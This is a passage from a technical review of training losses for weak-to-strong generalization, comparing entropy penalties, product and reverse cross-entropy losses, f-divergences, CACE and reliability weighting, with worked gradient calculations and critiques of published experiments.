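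The push from a hardened self-target also shrinks as the student nears certainty, but it is largest at the threshold. It equals a(1 − p) above the threshold and −ap below it, so with a = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, it jumps from −0.25 to +0.25 as p rises past the threshold. It adds 0.05 for A, the sure student, and 0.20 for B, the unsure one. The entropy penalty reverses this order and gives A twice as much support as B.

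At a = 0.5, this support is never enough to keep a disagreement. When the student favors class 1 and the label favors class 0, the label's pull is proportional to p − q, which is more than p − 0.5, while the entropy term p(1 − p)z is always less than p − 0.5. A free logit therefore crosses to the weak label's side from any starting point. The penalty then changes direction, and the student settles at about 0.05, well below the label of 0.2. With the same mixing weight, the original loss lets the student keep every disagreement with a soft label.

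The outcome changes at a = 0.75. Both students start with a pull of about −0.03, but A settles at 0.86 while B falls to near 0.02. With a weak label of 0.2, students that start above a confidence of 0.67 keep their answer, and those that start below it switch to the weak label's answer. A also switches if the label is a more confident 0.05, and B can keep its answer if the label is a less confident 0.4. A fixed weight with an entropy penalty can therefore settle disagreements according to the confidence of both models, which the AdaptConf formula did not do with either sign in these examples. However, the range is narrow, since for a label of 0.2 this effect begins only at about a = 0.73. EleutherAI gives a weight of 0.5 for its hardened loss and no separate value for the entropy loss. In its tests, the entropy loss was not convincingly better than plain fine-tuning.

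Burns and colleagues tried two losses of this kind in 2023, an entropy term and the simpler −(p − 0.5)². (The printed sign of the entropy term would push predictions toward 0.5, contrary to its stated purpose, so it is probably a misprint.) Both losses helped in early experiments that trained only a linear classifier on frozen representations. In full fine-tuning they generally did worse than the original confidence loss, and they gave negative results on highly imbalanced data or without the rebalancing procedure. This is probably because they push predictions away from a fixed midpoint of 0.5, which can strengthen a lean toward one class. The batch-balanced threshold guards against this.

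### Sharpened targets

AdaptConf uses a temperature to adjust its mixing weight, but a temperature T can also move the self-target between soft and hard, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). T = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and as T approaches zero the target becomes the hard class. At T = 0.5, the self-target is 0.99 for A and 0.69 for B. With a = 0.5 and a constant target, the pulls are −0.31 and −0.15, and both students still end on the weak label's side. Like the entropy penalty, a mildly sharpened target gives no push to a student at exactly 0.5.

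The temperature can also depend on the student's confidence. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) does this for models that adapt to a single unlabeled test image. The method makes several altered views of the image, computes a prediction for each, and sets the temperature of each view to

T = T_max − (T_max − T_min) · c,

where c is the probability of the view's top class. Confident views get a low temperature and a sharp distribution. The target is the average over all views, and training moves the prediction for the original image toward it.

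This experiment uses no weak labels, but its temperature rule could be applied to weak-to-strong learning. With T_min = 0.1 and T_max = 1, chosen here only for illustration, the self-target is almost 1 for A and 0.71 for B. A gets the same support as from a hardened target, while B gets 0.05 instead of 0.20. With a = 0.75, A would settle at 0.79 and B would cross to the weak label's side. The rule relies on the student's confidence being informative, so whether it works in a real weak-to-strong run is an open question.

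*Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adjusts temperatures in the opposite direction. The method is designed for ordinary distillation, where the teacher is usually the better model. It smooths confident teacher labels more than uncertain ones, so that all labels have similar entropy, and then gives larger weights to examples on which both teacher and student are confident. This combination would be risky for weak-to-strong learning, because the smoothing moves a label of 0.05 closer to one of 0.4, and the weighting trains the student more strongly toward the teacher's label when the two confidently disagree, which is where a strong student has the best chance of being right.

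A soft target can also draw on predictions for other inputs. *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* (2025) trains networks to assign a class to every pixel when only some pixels have labels. It estimates soft labels for the rest by minimizing a joint loss that includes a term linking neighboring pixels. It avoids hard labels because they cannot represent uncertainty about a pixel's class. The neighbors supply information that the pixel's own prediction lacks, so the target does not cancel out of the gradient as a plain copy of p does. The same is true of the average over altered views.

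### The product loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a target that multiplies the two models' probabilities. In their released code, the target for class 1 is

t = p^v · q^u / [p^v · q^u + (1 − p)^v · (1 − q)^u],

and the loss is CE(t, p). The exponents u and v set the influence of the weak label and the student, and both are 1 by default. The code blocks gradients through the target. It also accepts a warm-up setting of 10% of training but never uses it, so the student's prediction enters at full strength from the first step. This does little harm, because the code starts the output layer at zero. Every initial prediction is then 0.5, and the product of 0.5 with the weak label, after normalization, is simply the weak label.

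The product is easiest to understand in logits. Write ℓ = log(q/(1 − q)) for the logit of the weak label. Then

logit of the target = v · z + u · ℓ.

When both exponents are 1, the target's logit is the sum of the two models' logits. For A, the sum is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which gives a target of 0.69 and a pull of −0.21. For B, the sum is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98, which gives a target of 0.27 and a pull of −0.33. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the product loss reduces the pull by 70% for A, where the student is confident, and by 18% for B, where it is unsure.

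The pull also depends on the weak label's own confidence. For student B, an uncertain label of 0.45 has a pull of −0.05, a third of its pull under plain fine-tuning, while a confident label of 0.05 keeps almost all of its pull (−0.53 instead of −0.55). The loss therefore gives less weight both to labels that are close to a guess and to labels that contradict a confident student prediction, without a separate weighting formula.

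The pull is always in the same direction, though, because adding a negative ℓ puts the target below the student's current prediction. As the prediction falls, the target falls too, and the two meet only at certainty. The next table compares the losses for A and B, again calculated for a single free logit, with a weak label of 0.2 and a mixing weight of 0.5 where the loss has one.

| Loss | Pull on A | Pull on B | Where both settle |
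|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.70 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Soft self-target, held constant | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Entropy penalty | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Self-target sharpened with T = 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Original loss | −0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Product loss | −0.21 | −0.33 | 0 |

The product loss thus starts with the weakest push on the confident student and ends with the most extreme prediction on the weak label's side. One explanation is that it counts the weak label more than once. If the two models' errors were independent, both models were well calibrated and both classes were equally common, multiplying the models' odds would correctly combine their evidence, and A's combined probability of 0.69 would be a reasonable place to stop. But the loss recomputes the product at every step. After the first step, the student's prediction already reflects the weak label, and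 the next target multiplies that label in again.

The product loss delays the switch to a wrong label. With small steps and a free logit, B takes about 1.1 times as long to cross 0.5 as under plain fine-tuning, and A takes about 1.7 times as long. A student at 0.99 takes 5.5 times as long. Meanwhile, other examples can keep the student on the correct side of 0.5, because a wrong label to which the student assigns very low probability contributes little to the shared gradient. But the student must first become confident in the correct label, which it can only do by generalizing from other examples before it fits the wrong one.

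The benefit should therefore be greatest in short training runs. The released code defaults to two passes over the data, and Lang and colleagues also used two passes for their product-loss baseline. With enough passes, even a small pull adds up, and the student moves toward the weak model's hard classes with more certainty than the weak model had. Burns and colleagues stopped training their language models early, based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. This limits the drift but does not detect when the student begins to copy mistakes.

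The student's stopping point depends on the exponents. The geometric mean sets both to one half, which makes the pulls −0.30 for A and −0.22 for B. The student then stops exactly at the weak label, as it does under plain fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tried this version and saw no improvement over the product.

Raising the student's exponent to 2 and leaving the label's at 1 changes the pull to +0.05 for A and −0.24 for B. A student more confident than the weak label becomes more certain of its own prediction, while a less confident one is pulled toward the label's class. For a label of 0.2, the threshold is p = 0.8. This is close to what an adaptive loss should do, but it also lets the student reinforce its own confident mistakes.

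The exponent v is the inverse of a temperature applied to the student's prediction. If training has made the student overconfident, a smaller v would correct for it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* offers some support for doing this without true labels. One of its training methods produced confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones better than standard training did, but the scores were badly calibrated. A single temperature per round, chosen without labels, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.147 to 0.094 and preserved the better separation. Those experiments had no weak model, so they do not show that the same temperature would suit a product target.

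Burns and colleagues reported that the product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks in preliminary experiments but did poorly compared with the original confidence loss. They still saw a practical use for it because it needs no batch threshold and might be adaptable to text-generation tasks.

### What soft weak labels add

All of these calculations use soft weak labels, and the product loss depends on them. If the weak label is exactly 0, the product for class 1 is also 0 whatever the student predicts, so the target equals the label and the product loss becomes plain fine-tuning on hard labels.

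Soft labels also matter under plain fine-tuning. For an undecided student at p = 0.5, a weak label of 0.45 exerts a pull of −0.05 and a label of 0.05 a pull of −0.45. After hardening, both exert a pull of −0.5. If the weak model is well calibrated, the first hardened label is wrong 45% of the time and the second 5% of the time, yet both have the same influence. Soft labels therefore already provide a form of uncertainty weighting, which a new weighting scheme has to improve on. Some later losses also use the label's confidence directly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses it to choose between ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, which would be impossible with hard labels.

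The experimental evidence for soft labels is mostly indirect. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard ones for chess, where the label was the weak model's most likely move, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the labels. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a simplified mathematical model in which the weak labels are close to random guessing. They conclude from the case with several labels per example that training on the weak model's logits is valuable when these are available. Logits carry the same information about confidence as soft labels.

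*JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) directly compared soft and hard teacher labels in ordinary distillation, training an X-ray classifier on each with other settings matched. Balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher on average with soft labels, well within the sampling uncertainty. However, the method first discarded every example on which the teacher's confidence was below a threshold. The remaining labels were all fairly confident, so hardening changed them little. The comparison therefore does not cover low-confidence examples, where soft labels should matter most.

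Another distillation study suggests that the quality of the teacher's probabilities can matter a good deal. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which account for uncertainty about their own parameters. In one pair of image classifiers, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26% more accurate, yet its student's accuracy improved by 3.18%. The difference in teacher accuracy seems too small to explain this, so better probabilities are the likely cause. Changing the labels' temperature also affected students of Bayesian teachers less, as one would expect if those labels needed less correction.

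That result may not fully apply to the two-class tasks of weak-to-strong learning. A soft label over many classes also indicates which wrong classes resemble the right one, but with two classes it contains only the weak model's confidence. Its value then depends on how well that confidence tracks the label's chance of being correct.

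## Reverse cross-entropy and blends that follow the weak model's uncertainty

A weak label of 0.5 doesn't indicate which class is correct, but plain fine-tuning still trains the student toward it. A student that predicts 0.9 gets a pull of −0.4 from such a label, even if its answer is right. Reverse cross-entropy removes this pull by swapping the two models' predictions in the loss. A group based at Renmin University of China has studied reverse cross-entropy for weak-to-strong learning in several papers since early 2025, and the group's latest method applies it only to the weak model's least confident labels.

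### Exchanging the two models' places

Reverse cross-entropy swaps q and p in the formula for ordinary (forward) cross-entropy:

RCE(q, p) = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

As a function of p, this is a straight line with slope −ℓ, where ℓ = log(q/(1 − q)) is the weak label's logit. Multiplying the slope by p(1 − p), as in the earlier derivations, gives

pull = p(1 − p) · ℓ.

With q = 0.2, ℓ is −1.39, so the pull is −0.12 on the confident student A (p = 0.9) and −0.33 on the uncertain student B (p = 0.6). Reverse cross-entropy therefore pulls B harder than A, the opposite of plain fine-tuning.

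The factor ℓ is zero for a weak label of 0.5 and grows as the label becomes more confident. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the student is undecided and shrinks to zero as the student becomes certain. For a free logit and small gradient steps, A takes 2.2 times as long to cross to the weak label's side as it does under plain fine-tuning, and a student at 0.99 takes about ten times as long. B takes about the same time under both losses.

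All of them cross eventually, though. The loss is linear in the student's probability, so it has no minimum between 0 and 1, and a free logit keeps moving toward class 0 for any q below 0.5. A label of 0.45 moves the student to the same endpoint as a label of 0.05, but more slowly.

The product loss has the same endpoint and is almost the same loss for uncertain labels. Its target has the logit z + ℓ, so for small ℓ the distance from the student's prediction to the target is approximately p(1 − p) · ℓ. With a weak label of 0.45, reverse cross-entropy pulls A and B by −0.018 and −0.048, and the product loss pulls them by −0.020 and −0.049. The two losses differ for confident labels because the product loss never pulls a student by more than its distance from the label's class, while the pull of reverse cross-entropy grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 and is infinite for a hard label.

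Some evidence from image segmentation suggests that reverse cross-entropy and the product loss both cope well with uncertain labels. *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* found that reverse cross-entropy tolerated much higher label uncertainty than forward cross-entropy, and that a third loss, collision cross-entropy, worked best of the three for self-labeling. Collision cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that two classes drawn at random, one from each distribution, are the same. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit is the same as the product loss's.

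### Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals cross-entropy minus an entropy:

forward KL = CE(q, p) − H(q), reverse KL = RCE(q, p) − H(p).

In the forward direction, the subtracted entropy belongs to the weak label and is constant, so forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy train the student identically. In the reverse direction, it belongs to the student and changes during training. The pull of reverse KL is

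p(1 − p) · (ℓ − z),

which is zero when the student's logit z equals ℓ, that is, when p = q. Unlike reverse cross-entropy, reverse KL therefore has its minimum at the weak label and still draws a confident student toward 0.5 when the label is 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL plus the entropy penalty from EleutherAI's tests with a weight of 1, and this penalty exactly cancels the part of the pull that would bring the student back to q.

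The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two distributions symmetrically. It compares each with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The pull of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ p(1 − p) · (logit(m) − z), which is also zero when p = q. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) had already proposed this divergence for ordinary training on faulty labels, partly because it is bounded. A hard label that contradicts the student therefore adds a limited amount to the loss, whereas in reverse cross-entropy it adds an infinite amount.

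The table compares the four losses for a single free logit.

| Loss | A, label 0.2 | B, label 0.2 | A, label 0.5 | B, label 0.5 | Endpoint for label 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.12 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

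Adam cancels a constant factor shared by all gradients, so the ratio of the pull on A to the pull on B matters more than their absolute size. This ratio is 1.75 for plain fine-tuning, 0.92 for Jensen-Shannon, 0.75 for reverse KL and 0.38 for reverse cross-entropy.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, give a different reason for preferring the reverse losses. If a student cannot match the weak model exactly, forward KL makes it spread its probability over every class the weak model considers possible. Reverse KL lets it concentrate on the weak model's main choice and ignore the smaller probabilities, which they expect to be mostly noise. This argument needs at least three classes, since with two classes the smaller probability is one minus the larger. Their experiments all use two classes, so the factor p(1 − p) more likely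 explains any benefit there.

### A guarantee for reverse KL

Yao and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a student trained with reverse KL must outperform its weak model:

KL(truth‖student) ≤ KL(truth‖weak) − KL(student‖weak).

The student's error is at most the weak model's error minus the disagreement between the two models. The proof resembles a fact from geometry. If a convex region contains the target, moving from a point outside the region to the nearest point inside it always reduces the distance to the target. Here the weak model is the outside point, the functions the student can learn form the region, and training finds the function in that region nearest to the weak model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju independently proved a similar result at about the same time.

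The theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, so that the average of any two is also in the set, and that the set contains the true labeling function. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum on unlimited data. A second theorem doesn't require the set to contain the true labeling function or the data to be unlimited, but it adds error terms, which shrink as the dataset grows and as the strong ceiling improves.

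The guarantee does not strictly cover the case Yao and colleagues have in mind, in which only the last linear layer of a well-pretrained student is fine-tuned. The average of two linear functions is linear, but the theorem's convexity condition applies to probabilities, and a single linear classifier usually can't produce the average of two classifiers' probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a later paper by Xu, Yao and colleagues, points out that classification typically violates the condition for this reason.

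The result for reverse cross-entropy is much weaker. It bounds the student's cross-entropy by log k plus half the difference between the weak model's cross-entropy and the disagreement, where k is the number of classes. For two classes, log k is 0.69, the cross-entropy of a coin flip, though Yao and colleagues call it negligible. If the weak model's cross-entropy is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.1, the bound allows the student a cross-entropy of 0.89, far worse than the weak model's.

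### Experiments with the reverse losses

Yao and colleagues tested the losses on two preference datasets: CAI-Harmless, which is about avoiding harmful responses, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In both, each example is a user's message with two responses, and the model has to pick the one labeled as better. The student trained on 4,000 weak labels for one epoch, and the scores are averages over three runs.

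With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat forward cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia models, the reverse losses outperformed the forward losses in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia models produce labels with less noise, which leaves less for a reverse loss to correct.

They also tested newer Qwen2.5 models on CAI-Harmless. The table gives accuracy in percent.

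| Weak model and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.36 | 95.28 |
| 3B, 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 96.10 | 95.80 |
| 7B, 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.82 | 96.51 |

Cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient, so any difference between their columns, which reaches 0.32 points, comes from random variation between runs. Reverse cross-entropy beats the better of the two by 0.20 to 0.38 points. Reverse KL beats it by at most 0.21 points and loses to it once. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is consistent but about as large as the noise, and reverse KL has hardly any advantage here.

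### Adding the original loss's self-target

In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues kept the second term of the original confidence loss and replaced only the first:

L = (1 − α) · RCE(q, p) + α · CE(h, p).

They used α = 0.2 because they worried that a larger weight would make training unstable at their batch size of 16. On CAI-Harmless with six GPT-2 pairs, this version consistently outperformed the same loss with ordinary cross-entropy.

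The pull explains what changes. With a threshold of 0.5, a student that favors class 1 against a label that favors class 0 gets

pull = (1 − p) · [α − (1 − α) · p · |ℓ|].

For q = 0.2 and α = 0.2, this is −0.08 for A and −0.19 for B, compared with −0.54 and −0.24 for the original loss at the same α, so the confident student is much better protected. For a free logit, the student can keep disagreeing with labels above 0.375 under ordinary cross-entropy and above 0.378 under the reverse version, which is almost the same range.

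At α = 0.5, the original loss protects every disagreement with a soft label, but the reverse version does so only if |ℓ| is below 2, meaning a weak label above 0.12. If the label is more confident than that, the student switches to the weak model's answer. With q = 0.2, both A and B settle at 0.72. Using reverse cross-entropy in the original loss makes the outcome depend more sensibly on the weak model's confidence, even with the same α for all examples. Yao and colleagues did not test this setting, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

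### Other divergences

In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to f-divergences, a wider family of losses. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by applying a convex function f to the ratio of their probabilities. The family includes forward and reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, the Hellinger distance and Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of forward and reverse KL.

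Reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence consistently outperformed cross-entropy. When the researchers added noise to 10% to 40% of the weak labels, the Hellinger distance was the most robust. Jensen-Shannon stood out only at 50% noise, where it and Pearson's χ² divergence consistently beat cross-entropy. This is a weak reason to use Jensen-Shannon, because two-class labels carry almost no usable information when half of them are reversed. Lang and colleagues later tested the reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon losses alongside the original loss.

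The f-divergence paper also proves that minimizing one f-divergence together with the original loss's confidence term is equivalent to minimizing another f-divergence with a suitably transformed confidence term. In principle, changing the divergence can therefore have the same effect as changing the self-target. But the transformation can vary between examples, so the theorem does not imply that all divergences produce the same student when α and the self-target are fixed.

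### Why disagreement can help the student

The theorem for reverse KL doesn't explain why a real student should end up closer to the truth than its weak model. Xu and colleagues explain this with a bias-variance decomposition, which splits a model's expected error into two parts. If we trained the same weak model many times on different samples of data, some mistakes would appear in every version (bias), and others would change from version to version (variance). Averaging the versions would remove the variance but leave the bias.

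Their result concerns averages over such repeated training:

student's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement + residual.

The residual is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the weak models that could have led to the same student. For cross-entropy, this is an average of log probabilities. If the student matches the average exactly, the residual is zero and the student's gain over the weak model equals the disagreement. Random disagreement doesn't help, because it also increases the residual.

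The proof works for any Bregman divergence, a class of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. It doesn't require a convex set of functions or a student that can represent the truth. For squared error, Xu and colleagues show in a ridge regression example that the residual vanishes as the student becomes much larger than the weak model, while the disagreement stays above zero. They only conjecture a similar result for cross-entropy.

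With KL divergence, the disagreement term is the reverse cross-entropy between the two models minus the entropy of the student's predictions. At a given reverse cross-entropy, a student with lower entropy therefore has a larger guaranteed gain, provided that the residual does not grow. Xu and colleagues see this as support for the original confidence loss, which makes the student's predictions more confident. But the residual also includes the student's distance from the truth, so making wrong predictions more confident can increase the residual by more than the entropy falls.

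Their measurements support part of this account. On Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews labeled as positive or negative, students trained on the combined predictions of several weak models had a lower test loss than students trained on the predictions of one. But bias was much larger than variance in these tests, and larger students improved mainly by reducing bias. Averaging out the weak model's variable mistakes therefore seems to explain only part of the gain.

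### What happens when weak labels lose their confidence

Xu and colleagues then compared the losses on artificially uncertain labels. They moved every weak label toward 0.5 by the formula

q′ = 0.5 + a · (q − 0.5),

with a as low as 0.001, which turns a label of 0.2 into 0.4997. Accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy fell quickly as a decreased, while reverse cross-entropy kept it high even at 0.001. It was also more robust than reverse KL.

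When the target is very close to 0.5, small random movements in the student's prediction outweigh the label under ordinary cross-entropy, and most of the training signal just pushes the prediction back to 0.5. Under reverse cross-entropy, the pull is tiny but always toward the label's class. Xu and colleagues found that the gradients of reverse cross-entropy were indeed smaller but more consistent in direction, and that the student moved further from its starting point.

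However, the smoothing never changes which class a label favors, so the smoothed labels are correct exactly as often as the originals. The test therefore covers a weak model that understates its confidence. A weak model that is truly unsure is also wrong more often, so the student needs to give the label less weight. Reverse cross-entropy does this through ℓ, but the smoothing test does not measure whether this helps.

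### Confidence-Adaptive Cross Entropy

Xu and colleagues combine the two directions in a loss they call Confidence-Adaptive Cross Entropy (CACE). It uses reverse cross-entropy for a weak label whose confidence is below a threshold c and ordinary cross-entropy for all others. For two classes, the confidence of a weak label is

|q − 0.5|,

and for K classes it is

1 − H(q)/log K,

where H(q) is the entropy of the label's probabilities. This is 0 for a uniform label and 1 for a hard one. Before training the student, they set c so that a chosen share of the training examples, η, falls below it. They tried 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

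For an uncertain label of 0.45, ordinary cross-entropy pulls A by −0.45 and B by −0.15. CACE reduces these pulls to −0.02 and −0.05, so the example has little effect on either student. The switch also matters when the two models agree. A student at 0.1 and a label of 0.45 both favor class 0, but ordinary cross-entropy would still pull the student toward 0.5 by +0.35. With reverse cross-entropy, the pull is −0.02, so the student stays confident.

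The loss changes abruptly at the threshold. If c is 0.1, labels just below and just above 0.4 get different losses, and the pull on A is −0.50 on one side and −0.04 on the other. The student's confidence does not affect which loss applies.

The tests covered six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models on each of the two preference datasets, three Qwen pairs on Amazon Polarity, and two pairs on ImageNet, where AlexNet supervised a pretrained ResNet-50 or vision transformer (ViT). Each experiment used at least three random seeds. The comparison also included symmetric cross-entropy, an older loss for noisy labels that adds the two cross-entropies with fixed weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged here over the pairs for each text dataset.

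| Data | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Original loss | CACE | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless, 6 pairs | 95.23 | 94.93 | 95.15 | 95.54 | 95.31 |
| HH-RLHF, 6 pairs | 67.36 | 68.03 | 67.96 | 68.38 | 68.65 |
| Amazon Polarity, 3 pairs | 95.93 | 96.33 | 96.40 | 96.77 | 96.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 61.70 | 44.67 | 61.69 | 61.70 | 61.72 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 66.68 | 54.63 | 68.06 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

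CACE beat the original loss in 16 of the 17 individual comparisons, with a median lead of 0.35 points. The largest leads were 1.97 points on ImageNet with the vision transformer and 1.47 on HH-RLHF with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B. CACE never scored below ordinary cross-entropy.

Reverse cross-entropy on its own helped for all six pairs on HH-RLHF, but it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy for five of the six on CAI-Harmless, where Yao and colleagues had found it superior. This pattern fits the theory, since HH-RLHF is the harder task and presumably produces more uncertain labels. But the conflicting results on CAI-Harmless show that these small differences depend heavily on the setup.

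On ImageNet, reverse cross-entropy lost 17 points with one student and 12 with the other. Xu and colleagues do not explain this, but its multi-class formula suggests a cause. The pull on a class is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. An untrained student spreads its probability over 1,000 classes, so the correct class starts at about 0.001 and barely moves, while any class that gains probability early is pulled more strongly. CACE avoids most of this problem because at least 70% of its examples use ordinary cross-entropy.

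The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. For CACE, the symmetric loss and the original loss, Xu and colleagues report the best result among several settings and describe no validation set for choosing it. Ordinary and reverse cross-entropy had only one setting each. If the scores for a given setting have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, picking the best of four adds about 0.2 points by luck. This affects the comparison with ordinary cross-entropy, where CACE's median lead is 0.39 points. It does not favor CACE over the original loss, which had six settings to CACE's four.

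The baseline may also have been run with its weights swapped. In the original loss, the weight on the student's own predictions starts at zero and rises. Xu and colleagues print the formula with the rising weight on the weak label instead, so the student would start by training entirely on its own predictions. This may be a notation error, since the baseline scores close to or above ordinary cross-entropy. If they ran the formula as printed, part of CACE's lead comes from a weakened baseline.

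It is also unclear whether the threshold is necessary. Symmetric cross-entropy has no threshold, yet it beat CACE in 7 of the 17 comparisons, including 5 of the 6 on HH-RLHF. Most of the benefit may come simply from including some reverse cross-entropy.

### When the weak model is confidently wrong

All of these losses treat the weak model's confidence as a sign that its label is correct. When a label is confident but wrong, reverse cross-entropy can do more damage than plain fine-tuning. If the student is at 0.5 and the wrong label is 0.01, the pull is −1.15 under reverse cross-entropy and −0.49 under plain fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues give 0.001 as the smallest probability in their experiments, and at that value the pull under reverse cross-entropy is −1.73.

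Under reverse cross-entropy, a wrong label pulls much less on a student that is already sure of the right answer. At p = 0.99, the same label of 0.01 has a pull of −0.05, compared with −0.98 under plain fine-tuning. The outcome therefore depends on whether the student learns the correct pattern from other examples before the wrong labels take effect.

Yao and colleagues tested this by swapping the weak model's probabilities for the two responses in part of the CAI-Harmless training data, which turned confident correct labels into equally confident wrong ones. The table shows accuracy with 40% of the labels swapped.

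| Weak model and student | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2-Medium | 72.80 | 81.83 | 80.63 |
| GPT-2, GPT-2-Large | 84.73 | 85.88 | 91.35 |
| GPT-2-Medium, GPT-2-Large | 85.93 | 88.55 | 88.73 |

Reverse cross-entropy beat forward cross-entropy in 10 of 12 comparisons with 10% to 40% of the labels swapped. Each result comes from a single run, but several of the differences are far larger than those on unaltered labels. With half of the labels swapped, the results were erratic. Most students fell well below 50%, and reverse KL did worse than forward KL in two of the three pairs. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

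These swaps are easier to overcome than the mistakes of a real weak model. At rates below 50%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones among examples of every kind, so the student can learn the right pattern and then resist the wrong labels. A real weak model tends to make the same mistake on similar examples. For instance, if it confidently prefers the longer response whenever the two differ in length, the student sees no correct labels for cases where the shorter one is better. The bias-variance result has the same limit, since averaging weak models does not remove a mistake they all make.

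CACE offers no extra protection in this case because it uses ordinary cross-entropy for confident labels. A wrong label of 0.05 pulls student A, which is sure of its answer, by −0.85 under CACE, but would pull it by only −0.26 under reverse cross-entropy. CACE also reduces the influence of uncertain labels, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining influence.

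## Weighting or filtering weak labels by estimated reliability

A loss that estimates a weak label's reliability only from the probability in the label can't detect a confident mistake. Other methods gather more evidence by asking the weak model the same question several times, comparing it with other weak models, or training a small network to recognize its errors. They use this evidence to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and this reliability score determines how much the label counts.

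### Muting a label without giving the student a vote

Most of these methods change only the example weight w. With w = 0.3, the loss gradients for the sure student A (p = 0.9) and the unsure student B (p = 0.6) are both 30% as large as under plain fine-tuning, and training still moves both students toward the weak label. A weight can therefore reduce or remove a label's influence, but unlike the self-target in the confidence loss, it doesn't use the student's own prediction to change the target.

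The usefulness of a weight therefore depends on how accurate the reliability score is. The advantage of weighting this way is that the score doesn't depend on the student, so growing more confident in a mistake doesn't give the student more influence over training.

### Weighting and filtering at equal total weight

Filtering removes labels with low reliability scores, while weighting keeps them but gives them less influence. To compare the two fairly, both should use the same total weight. Suppose there are 100 hard weak labels, of which fifty belong to easy questions and are right 90% of the time, and fifty belong to difficult questions and are right 60% of the time. A perfect reliability score r would be 0.9 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

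A natural weight for a label with estimated reliability r is 2r − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain label. This gives each easy question a weight of 0.8 and each hard one 0.2, for a total weight of 50. Keeping only the easy questions, at full weight, gives the same total.

| | Weight per easy question | Weight per hard question | Share of total weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
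| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Weighting by 2r − 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 10% |

Filtering gives the cleanest training signal, but it leaves the student with no labels for the hard questions. Weighting keeps those labels, with a total weight of 6 on the correct ones and 4 on the wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, that majority is enough for the student to learn the right pattern, as with the swapped labels in the reverse cross-entropy tests. Removing the hard questions is safer if the 20 wrong labels all share some feature.

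Weighting also averages out random variation better. It gives an effective sample size of 74, compared with 50 for filtering, by a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

### Asking the weak model several times

Guo and Yang (2024), a different group from the one behind AdaptConf, measured reliability in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* by how often the weak model gives the same answer to different versions of a question. They shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rephrase math problems. If the weak model's answer changes when only the wording or the order of the options changes, it is probably guessing.

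Let f_k be the share of the N answers to a question that give answer k. The first method is a filter. It calculates the entropy of the answers,

−Σ f_k log f_k,

which is zero when all answers agree, and keeps the half of the questions with the lowest values. The second method keeps every question and gives each answer the reliability score

S_k = exp(f_k/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T), with T = 0.2.

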